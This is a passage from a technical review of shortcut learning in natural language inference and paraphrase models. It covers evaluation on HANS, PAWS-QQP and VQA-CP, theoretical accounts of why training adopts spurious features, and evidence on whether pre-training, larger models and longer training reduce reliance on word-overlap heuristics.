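| Original, with 40% of its "entailment" answers changed at random | 60% | 46% | 53% |
| A model that has learned some grammar | 98% | 46% | 72% |

The middle column of scores alone does not distinguish the last two models, so studies need to report both halves of HANS.

Real results can mix the two cases. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested product of experts, a debiasing method that uses a weak model to capture superficial cues. It raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS from 29.3% to 62.2%, but lowered it on the entailment half from 98.5% to 71.6%. Overall accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 66.9%. Randomly changing 27% of the original model's "entailment" answers to "non-entailment" would have caused the same loss on the entailment half and raised accuracy on the non-entailment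 half to about 49%. The method did better than that, but random changes could account for more than half of its 33-point gain.

Overall accuracy is a partial safeguard against models that favor one label on HANS, because the two labels are equally common. It is much less useful on PAWS-QQP, where about 69% of the pairs are not paraphrases. A model that labeled every pair a non-paraphrase would score about 69%, more than twice BERT's 33.5%.

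Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal the shift either. A model could become less likely to answer "entailment" only when all the words overlap, and such pairs make up less than 1% of MNLI, according to the original HANS study.

An extreme case comes from VQA-CP, a popular test of answering questions about pictures, whose data is arranged so that answers common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that used only the first few words of the question and picked answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It got 83% of the yes/no questions right, more than any published method they listed. On questions held out from the training data it got 55%, while an ordinary model got 79%. They recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data. Researchers usually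 retrained the model on a more balanced dataset before measuring its accuracy on data resembling its training data, which hid the loss.

### Templates and tuning

Zhou and colleagues worked out how much it matters that all the pairs in HANS come from only 30 templates. Let C_i be 1 if a model gets item i right and 0 if it does not. For a test of N items, the variance of accuracy between runs is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(C_i) + (2/N²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(C_i, C_j)

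Part of the variance in a score between runs comes from items changing independently, and the rest comes from items changing together. For BERT on HANS, independent changes alone would give a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but the actual figure was 1.51. On MNLI the figures were 0.18 and 0.24. The HANS items that changed together formed blocks that matched the templates, so a thousand pairs from one template are, in effect, more like one question repeated than a thousand separate questions. If we take the HANS figures at face value, a HANS score varies between runs about as much as a score on 130 unrelated pairs would. A margin of error that treats all 30,000 pairs as independent is therefore far too small.

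HANS also tests only pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. Rajaee and colleagues sorted SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise, and tested a BERT model trained on MNLI. When all the words overlapped, the model got 13.3% of the non-entailment pairs right. When at least 80% but not all of them did, it got 83.0% right. When some words overlapped but fewer than 20%, the model was biased towards non-entailment instead, getting 96.7% of non-entailment pairs right but only 55.5% of entailment pairs. HANS cannot detect this second bias or show whether a training method reduces it.

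Tuning on data like the challenge set can raise scores without any change to the training method. Researchers normally save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that does best on validation data. Zhou and colleagues set aside 80% of HANS for this purpose and tested on the rest. BERT's average accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 61.6% when they chose the version by its MNLI score. A new method tuned on HANS would therefore have an advantage of almost 3 points over a baseline tuned on MNLI.

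Many challenge sets have no separate validation set, so it is tempting to tune on the test set. Teney and colleagues found that almost all methods for VQA-CP had been tuned this way. When they tuned the strength of their own simple debiasing method for the best overall test score, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 55.4%. But it rose only from 44.0% to 44.2% on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, which are harder to guess, and in-distribution accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

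Training on a few examples that resemble a challenge set can greatly raise a model's score on it. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) fine-tuned ESIM, a pre-BERT model trained on MNLI, on 100 examples from a word-overlap challenge set. This closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on the challenge set and on the original test. If an auxiliary dataset happens to contain a few hundred examples like those in the challenge set, they could produce a gain that has little to do with sharing an encoder between tasks.

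### Do other datasets reveal shortcuts?

Many studies test models on an existing dataset for the same task from a different source, instead of a challenge set. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined whether this works for question answering. They compared ten models trained on SQuAD. Five were among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and they trained the other five themselves.

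They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's validation questions using Mikula and colleagues' method and calculated the relative drop in accuracy on questions that the shortcut does not solve.

To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ, which considers every possible pair of models:

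τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.81 means the rankings agree on the order of about 41 pairs, and a τ of 0.09 means they agree on about 25, close to the number expected by chance. The table shows how well each dataset's ranking agreed with the average shortcut ranking. The last column is from a second experiment, in which the researchers trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts.

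| Dataset | τ when used for testing | Average accuracy drop when used for training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Scores on two of the five out-of-distribution datasets were much worse indicators of shortcut reliance than SQuAD's own validation score. The choice of dataset can change which model looks best. T5-Large came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, with an average shortcut drop of 4.65%, but the smallest drop was 3.61%, from an ELECTRA model that tied for first on SQuAD.

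With only ten models, small differences in τ mean little. Two unrelated rankings would have a τ beyond ±0.25 about a third of the time, so 0.70 and 0.81 are hard to tell apart, but 0.81 and 0.09 are not. SQuAD's figure may also be too high, because the shortcut measure uses the same questions as the in-distribution score. The study covers only known shortcuts in one task.

Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions mostly test whether a model can cope with their unusual formats, such as markers between sections of text. They also found no clear relation between how well a dataset works as a test and how well it works for training. TriviaQA was the best test for shortcuts, yet the model trained on it relied on them almost five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD. The models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied on shortcuts least, but they still showed significant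 reliance on three and four of the seven tested, respectively. The datasets share shortcuts, as Mikula and colleagues had also found, so a model that relies more heavily on a shortcut could even score higher on a new dataset.

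## Why does ordinary training produce shortcuts?

Ordinary training produces shortcuts for two reasons. First, if counterexamples are rare and the core feature is noisy, using the spurious feature lowers the average loss, so even a perfect training algorithm would use it. Second, gradient descent, the standard algorithm, tends to settle on whichever feature is easiest to learn, even when the core feature alone would predict every label correctly.

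### What the average loss rewards

Training minimises the average loss over all examples, and each example counts equally, so a rule that fails only on rare counterexamples costs little.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, reduce the problem to a model with two features. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and a spurious attribute s, which equals y in 90% of examples. The classifier sees only a noisy version of each:

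x_core ~ N(y, 0.6)  x_spur ~ N(s, 0.1)

The second number in each bracket is the variance. These values come from *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023), which used them to test an auxiliary task. In NLI, y would be whether the premise entails the hypothesis, and s would be whether the two use the same words. The variances make s much easier to read than y.

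A classifier that uses only the sign of x_core is right with probability Φ(1/√0.6) = Φ(1.29), or 90.2%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that uses only x_spur identifies s 99.9% of the time, but s is the wrong answer in a tenth of cases, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001, or 89.9%. The two rules therefore have nearly the same average accuracy.

A linear classifier can score each example as a·x_core + b·x_spur. The noise in this score has variance 0.6a² + 0.1b², so the classifier's accuracy is Φ((a + b)/√(0.6a² + 0.1b²)) where s and y agree, and Φ((a − b)/√(0.6a² + 0.1b²)) where they disagree.

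| Rule | s and y agree | s and y disagree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Spurious feature only | 99.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| Least-squares line (a = 0.41, b = 0.43) | 99.2% | 47.9% | 94.1% |
| Most accurate line (b = 0.64a) | 98.0% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The least-squares line does no better than a coin flip on counterexamples because its two weights almost cancel out. The most accurate line does better, and the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use leads to nearly the same line. But the most accurate line still loses about 23 points on counterexamples to gain 5 points on average. A more flexible classifier would not avoid this, because the best possible rule of any shape scores about 95% on average and 67% on counterexamples.

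In this model, the core feature is noisy, so the spurious feature adds evidence about the label as long as the test data resemble the training data. Learning the shortcut is therefore not a failure of training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression with many features, where relying on a spurious correlation can lower the in-distribution test loss.

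The best possible rule does worse on counterexamples when they are rarer. If s equals y in 70% of examples, it gets 83% of counterexamples right. At 99%, it gets only 31% right. In MNLI, by McCoy and colleagues' counts, the word-overlap rule matches the label in 89% of the examples it applies to. The analogy is loose because the core feature in NLI is probably less noisy than x_core, since careful readers can usually tell who did what to whom.

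Giving counterexamples more weight in the loss would solve the problem for a linear classifier with only these two inputs, but a model with many parameters can instead memorise the counterexamples. Sagawa and colleagues' simulation had 3,000 training examples, again with 90% agreement, and 100 noisy readings of each feature. At their noise levels, a rule that averages the core readings misclassifies about 476 training examples, while one that averages the spurious readings misclassifies about 300. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours the solution that leaves fewer examples to memorise, and they prove a version of this for linear models. In the simulation, large models fit every training example but misclassified about 55% of new examples in the worst group, even though the loss gave extra weight to the counterexamples.

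### Simple and frequent cues come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules over complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested it on artificial data, where they could define simplicity exactly as the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the two labels. In one dataset, a single threshold on one input gave the right label 95% of the time. Each other input predicted the label perfectly, but the positive and negative examples alternated in seven bands, so a classifier needed six thresholds to separate them.

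The networks scored about 95% on new examples. Scrambling the simple input reduced accuracy to 50%, while scrambling all the complex inputs made no difference. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple input, so they had enough capacity and data to learn the better rule. A search over learning rates and other settings did not help. This bias therefore lowers accuracy even in-distribution, unlike the shortcut in the two-feature model.

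The bands are an extreme case, and the networks were trained from scratch. A pre-trained encoder may already represent a complicated property of a sentence in a form that a simple output layer can use.

A linear model shows why one feature gets ahead early in training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the inputs are β_c·y and β_s·s, where β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core and spurious features, and s equals y in a share α of examples. If both weights start at zero, the first gradient step changes the core weight in proportion to β_c and the spurious weight in proportion to β_s(2α − 1). The spurious feature therefore takes the lead when

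β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

At α = 0.9, the shortcut feature has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature for training to favor it. Training can still favor a shortcut with a weaker correlation if the feature is strong enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a core feature that depends on a combination of two inputs, neither of which is informative alone. Word order is somewhat similar, since "doctor" and "actor" are little help in judging entailment until a model works out which one paid the other.

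For language tasks, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, explain shortcuts by how often words occur with each label. They score each word w for each label y by local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The first factor is large for frequent words, and the second for words strongly associated with one label. Suppose a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. Then a word that occurs 10,000 times, 60% of them in contradictions, scores over 300 times as high as a word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions. Ranked by this score, the words form a long-tailed distribution. The head consists largely of function words, negations, numbers and punctuation, while most content words are in the tail.

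Du and colleagues then used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to estimate how much each word contributed to BERT's prediction. The most influential word was in the top 5% of the ranking in 25.3% of MNLI training examples, and at least one of the three most influential words was in 66.0%. They interpret this as a strong preference for words at the head of the ranking, but they do not report how often a randomly chosen word would fall there. Since common words make up most of any text, that figure could also be high. Their finding that the most influential word was in the hypothesis for 76% of entailment examples and about 95% of the others is more convincing, because it fits the evidence that many labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

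Du and colleagues also argue that models learn shortcut examples first. They divided MNLI into a shortcut half and a hard half, and found that BERT's validation accuracy rose while it trained on the shortcut half and then fell when it trained on the hard half. The evidence is partly circular, because they identify shortcut examples partly by whether the model's attributions after the first epoch resemble its final ones.

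Their experiment with a planted cue is cleaner. They added a rare form of quotation mark to the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples, or about 3% of the training set. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, still scored 82% on ordinary MNLI data. But when every hypothesis in a harder test set began with the mark, it answered "entailment" every time. The cue was rare overall, but it was easy to detect and had almost no counterexamples, so frequency was not the only thing that mattered.

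The same order of learning appears in pre-training. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how models change during training, cites evidence that language models first learn how common individual words are and then which words follow which. It also warns that an apparent bias towards simplicity could be a bias towards frequent patterns, which tend to be simple in natural data. Shah and colleagues' data is evidence that frequency isn't the whole explanation, because the complex features in it were right more often than the simple one.

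More data can sometimes overcome the bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest total description of a rule and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, but saves an average of 0.1 bits per training example. The core rule then gives the shorter total description only above 10,000 examples. By the same logic, a very large dataset can lead a model to adopt complex cues that are unreliable, so Marty and colleagues predict that limiting the data sometimes helps.

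### When the core feature would be enough

A model can rely on a spurious linear feature even when an equally simple one predicts the label perfectly, so differences in complexity cannot explain every shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input was the label itself, which was enough on its own for perfect accuracy. Another was ten times the spurious attribute, which matched the label in 90% of the training examples, and the rest were random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On test data where the attribute matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

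Puli and colleagues explain this by the margin, m = y·f(x), which is positive when the classifier's score f(x) has the right sign. The usual loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), keeps falling as the margin grows, so training can always reduce it further. In a linear model, training moves towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The core input needs a weight of 1 to produce that margin, but the spurious input needs only 0.1 because its values are ten times as large. The spurious input pushes the scores of the roughly 100 counterexamples towards the wrong sign, and the classifier corrects for this with small weights on noise inputs that happen to fit those examples but don't help on new data.

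They prove that this happens when the spurious input is large enough, there are enough noise inputs, and counterexamples make up less than a tenth of the data. So the scarcity of counterexamples still matters, even though the spurious feature adds no information beyond the core feature.

One proposed remedy is a loss that discourages unequal margins. A classifier that uses only the perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, while one that uses the shortcut gives smaller margins to examples that contradict it. One version of the loss adds a penalty, λf(x)², to the usual loss. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity labels, four such losses raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. These figures are averages over only two runs. The result also doesn't confirm the explanation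 by itself. People can disagree about whether a comment is toxic, so the dataset may have no perfect core feature.

### Learning all examples at the same rate

The order in which a model learns its examples can also prevent it from correcting a shortcut later. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the score for the right answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. This gradient is therefore one-fiftieth as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. Once the model has solved most examples using a shortcut, those examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) uses the term "gradient starvation" for the way learning one predictive feature can inhibit the learning of another.

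In *Learning Is Not A Race*, Yang, Puli and Ranganath (2025) studied this in transformers, the type of network behind BERT and later language models. Each string began with a random letter, followed by 50 letters of padding and a marker, after which the model had to repeat the first letter. In 80% of strings, the padding repeated the next letter of the alphabet, so "g" was followed by a run of "h". In the other 20%, the padding was random. Copying the first letter always worked, but when the padding was a repeated letter, the model could also take any letter from it and go back one place in the alphabet.

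A four-layer transformer always got every training string and every easy test string right. But its accuracy on hard test strings fell as the researchers packed more strings into each context window, and in some settings the worst runs did no better than guessing among 26 letters. The loss on easy strings dropped to zero within the first 50 training steps, so after that only the hard strings produced a useful gradient. The model could either discover the copying rule or memorise the hard strings one by one, and longer contexts contained more noise that it could use to memorise them.

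Yang and colleagues propose making the model learn all examples at a similar rate. They add a penalty on large margins to the loss and use warm-up, which starts with a low learning rate and raises it over the first steps. On a harder version of the task, with five letters to copy and 2,000 letters of padding, a model trained with the ordinary loss got about 30% of test letters right, while one trained with the new method got all of them right. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to repeat a word planted in sentences from the King James Bible, where an extra copy of the word at the start of some sentences served as the shortcut. The new method raised accuracy from 86.3% to 98.1% on this test, and from 70.3% to 76.6% on the same test with Shakespeare. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, and warm-up alone helped only slightly.

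Each of these tasks has an exact answer that the model can find in the text. MNLI's labels are less certain, and a method that makes a model learn every example equally well could also make it learn the wrong labels.

The advice to start slowly still allows a high learning rate later, because warm-up limits only the early steps. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that high learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features across several datasets and models. They link the benefit to confident wrong answers on counterexamples, which produce large gradients. Puli and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate, combined with a stronger penalty on large weights, improved worst-group accuracy by 20 points on a dataset of celebrity photos. They suggest that this combination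 works by keeping margins from growing.

Another option is to change the data. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes training a language model briefly, finding the examples whose loss does not fall quickly, and then repeating or rephrasing them so that the model learns easy and difficult features at more similar speeds.

### Which of two features does a model adopt?

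Experiments on feature strength measure these preferences directly by training a model on data in which two features always agree, so either one explains the labels, and then testing it on examples where the features disagree.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested versions of RoBERTa on pairs of features, one a surface feature of a sentence and the other linguistic. Models with little pre-training could use the linguistic feature when it was the only cue available, but they strongly favoured the surface feature when both fit the training data. A model that can detect the linguistic feature therefore won't necessarily use it.

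The preference also depends on earlier training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put ambiguous examples in the prompts of two GPT-3 models, without changing their weights. On MNLI, the base model tended to rely on shallow features such as word overlap, while the instruction-tuned model tended to rely on entailment. The paper suggests that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks. On sentiment analysis, both models relied more on sentiment than on features like sentence length, so models do not always use the simplest available cue.

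Models also rely on some shortcuts more than others. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added watermarks to photos and found that an image classifier relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. They warn that removing one shortcut may increase reliance on a stronger one.

How much a model relies on a feature seems to depend largely on how easily it can extract that feature after pre-training and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provides for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) credits this finding to earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, and finds the same bias when reinforcement learning replaces ordinary fine-tuning. Counterexamples change the evidence, but an auxiliary task adds none to the target dataset, so if it weakens a shortcut, a likely reason is that it makes the core feature easier to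 extract.

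## Do pre-training, larger models and longer training help?

Pre-training could make the core feature of a task easier to extract before a model sees any labelled examples. Tu and colleagues measured how much pre-training helps before they tried adding auxiliary tasks. They fine-tuned five models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, then did the same with QQP and PAWS-QQP. Four of the models started from pre-trained weights, and the fifth used the BERT-base architecture with random starting weights. They trained each model for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the usual three or four. They kept the version of each model that did best on ordinary validation data and averaged the results over five seeds.

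| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, both model size and the amount of pre-training text seem to matter. RoBERTa-base has about a third as many parameters as BERT-large but was pre-trained on ten times as much text, and it scored slightly higher. The scores aren't broken down by label, but they could not have risen from 50% to 77% just because models answered "non-entailment" more often.

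Scores on PAWS-QQP barely changed. All five models scored far below the roughly 70% that a model would get by labelling every pair a non-paraphrase. The model without pre-training beat BERT-base by 4.5 points, though it was probably no better at handling word order. Most of the test pairs are non-paraphrases, so a model that is bad at recognising paraphrases can score higher just because it labels more pairs as non-paraphrases.

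### Learning from rare counterexamples

Tu and colleagues attribute both results to counterexamples already in the training sets. MNLI has 727 non-entailment pairs with complete word overlap, and QQP has 247 non-paraphrase pairs whose two sentences use exactly the same words. The researchers hypothesise that pre-trained models generalise from these few examples better than a model that starts from random weights.

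To test this, they ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise, then removed pairs starting with the highest share. The more they removed, the worse the models did on HANS. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models were close to chance, like the model without pre-training. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause this drop. RoBERTa-large was affected slightly less than the others.

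This is good evidence that the models need counterexamples, but weaker evidence that 727 are enough. The 6.4% of MNLI that was removed is about 25,000 pairs, or 35 times the number with complete overlap, so most of the removed pairs must have had at least one word in the hypothesis that was not in the premise. The models may have learned from these pairs that high overlap does not guarantee entailment.

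Scores on the three parts of HANS also fit the explanation. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are of the lexical overlap type, and the models did best on that part. BERT-base scored 75.8% on lexical overlap, 59.1% on constituent and 52.7% on subsequence. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9%, respectively.

QQP has counterexamples too, so the explanation also has to account for the poor results on PAWS-QQP. Tu and colleagues argue that the PAWS pattern takes more examples to learn. They fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 PAWS-QQP pairs, or on the same number of HANS pairs, and tested them on other pairs from the same source. On HANS, every model quickly reached 100%. On PAWS-QQP, accuracy rose slowly, and the models struggled to reach 90% even with all the training pairs. PAWS sentences are longer than those in HANS (20.7 words on average against 9.2) and have more complex grammar,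 and accuracy fell as length and complexity increased. The comparison makes HANS look easier than it is, because its training and test pairs come from the same 30 templates. Still, if nearly 12,000 examples are barely enough for PAWS, it is not surprising that the 247 counterexamples in QQP help little.

Counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI and QQP levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP kept rising until about the tenth. This probably explains much of the difference between the 62.5% on HANS in the table and the roughly 54% in the original HANS study. In MNLI, the training loss on non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

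Accuracy also rose on held-out pairs of the same kind, levelling off around epoch 10, so the model was not just memorising the ones it trained on. Tu and colleagues leave open why pre-trained models do not overfit to these examples. They warn against stopping training when ordinary validation accuracy stops improving, since accuracy on the counterexamples may still be rising.

### Size and training length

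Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, argue that both effects are larger and more consistent than Tu and colleagues suggest. They fine-tuned each model six times and tested it after one epoch and after six. Their measure of reliance on word overlap, called HEUR, is

HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic is right − accuracy where it is wrong

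A model that only compares words has a HEUR of 100. The table gives their median accuracies on the lexical overlap part of HANS, with the average of the two halves added.

| Model | Epochs | Entailment is correct | Entailment is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75% |
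| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96% |

BERT-base's HEUR fell from 93.7 to 18.5, but its average accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Randomly changing 36% of its early "entailment" answers would have caused the same loss of accuracy on the entailment half and raised accuracy on the other half to about 39%, so random changes could account for 35 of the 40 points that BERT-base gained there. A low HEUR is a good sign only if accuracy is high, because a model that guesses at random has a HEUR of zero.

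The results for the other three models are much more convincing. RoBERTa-base's accuracy rose from 10% to 77% on the non-entailment half and barely fell on the other half, while its accuracy on MNLI rose by only 1.2 points.

Longer training was less useful outside NLI. On PAWS-QQP, the best model was ELECTRA-large, which is pre-trained to spot words that another network has replaced. After six epochs it scored 56.6% overall and 42.0% on non-paraphrases. Bandel and colleagues also tested models on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They had crowdworkers reword questions to share more words with the passage. The shortcut is to treat a question with many shared words as answerable. ELECTRA-base recognised 54.6% of the unanswerable questions and ELECTRA-large 72.3%, but the last five epochs added less than a point to either score.

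They suspect that larger models do better because they learn more from rare text during pre-training. To test this, they took sentences from new Wikipedia articles and used versions of GPT-2 to rank them by probability. On the most probable fifth, BERT-large had 4% lower perplexity than BERT-base, meaning that it predicted the words slightly better. On the least probable fifth, its perplexity was 15% lower. For RoBERTa, the figures were 8% and 33%. The evidence is indirect, and the smaller models had little room for improvement on the probable sentences, where their perplexity was about 2.5 and a perfect score is 1.

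In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) also found that larger models did better on HANS, but only above a certain size. Four small versions of BERT, with 4 million to 42 million parameters, all scored 50% to 51%, even though the largest scored 15 points higher than the smallest on MNLI. BERT-base reached 54% and BERT-large 72%. But the number of parameters doesn't predict HANS scores well across different designs. ALBERT-base, which uses the same weights in every layer and so has only 11 million parameters, scored 67%.

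Those figures come from a widely used training program. When Bhargava and colleagues switched to their own program, BERT-base averaged 69% on HANS over 16 runs, with the same architecture and about the same accuracy on MNLI. That 15-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from BERT-base to BERT-large, so comparing HANS scores from different papers is risky.

BERT-base still scores poorly on HANS in recent work. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained it for three epochs, and it averaged 52% over ten runs and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of pairs. They note that training for more than ten epochs improves the score significantly. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report 52.4% overall and 9.5% on lexical overlap pairs where entailment is wrong.

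Other changes that Bhargava and colleagues tried mostly failed:

- Processing the premise and hypothesis in separate encoders, to discourage word-by-word comparison, left HANS accuracy between 51% and 53%.
- A method for removing superficial features from the model's output also scored at chance on HANS. It reached only 56% on MNLI, so the model had not learned the task well in the first place.
- Adapters, which are small trainable modules added to a network whose original weights stay fixed, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. With RoBERTa-base, the scores on HANS were 57% and 73%.

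Choosing the training data had mixed results. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on some easy MNLI examples, then on increasing amounts of "hard" ones, where a model had low confidence in the right label throughout an earlier training run. When trained on about a quarter of MNLI, RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS, but adding a further 13% of the data erased its gains on HANS. The researchers found no such subset for BERT-base.

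### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Fine-tuning can also make a model rely more on a shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, first tested RoBERTa-large on NLI zero-shot, meaning without any fine-tuning. They put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" as the missing word. Then they fine-tuned the same model on up to 512 examples per label. They did the same for QQP, with PAWS as the challenge set, and for SNLI, with the Scramble Test, which pairs sentences like "The woman is more cheerful than the man" with versions that swap the nouns. The QQP and PAWS figures are F1 scores, which count both missed and false detections, and the rest are accuracies.

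| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Fine-tuned, 512 per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Fine-tuned with penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the model on ordinary data but made it worse on all three challenge sets. On lexical overlap pairs in HANS, its median accuracy fell below 10% when entailment was the wrong label and reached 100% when it was the right one. This drop would be expected if counterexamples matter, because at MNLI's rate, a sample of 512 examples per label (1,536 in all) would include only about three pairs with complete overlap where entailment is wrong. Extra epochs did not restore the lost accuracy, even when the researchers trained on a small sample for 50 epochs. Longer training presumably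 helps only when there are enough counterexamples to learn from.

The last row of the table shows a partial remedy, a penalty for moving the weights away from their pre-trained values:

L = αL_task + (1 − α)(λ/2) Σ (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here L_task is the usual loss, θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its value after pre-training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program raises α during training, so the penalty matters most at the start. The penalty recovered 5 to 8 points on each challenge set and lowered scores on the ordinary sets by less than 2 points. Utama and colleagues regard the original drop as a kind of forgetting. But preserving the pre-trained weights is not enough by itself, since adapters preserve all of them and still did badly on HANS after training on all of MNLI.

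Much larger models can do better with even fewer examples. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned seven of Meta's OPT language models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They used as few as 16 MNLI examples, leaving out neutral pairs, and tested on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The smallest models did badly, and more training data improved their MNLI accuracy but not their HANS accuracy. In most runs of the three largest models, accuracy was at least as high on HANS as on MNLI.

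This result depends heavily on the researchers' choice to keep the version of each model that did best on HANS itself. When they chose by MNLI accuracy instead, only the largest models did well, and even the best of them averaged only about 60% on HANS. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 challenge examples were enough to identify the good versions, but collecting those examples requires already knowing about the shortcut. On PAWS-QQP, most of the models did about as well as always giving the more common label.

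### Can a model do without counterexamples?

Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps models learn from rare counterexamples but does not let them extrapolate when the training data contains none. Their removal test supports this for BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, but the conclusion is too strong as a general claim about pre-trained models.

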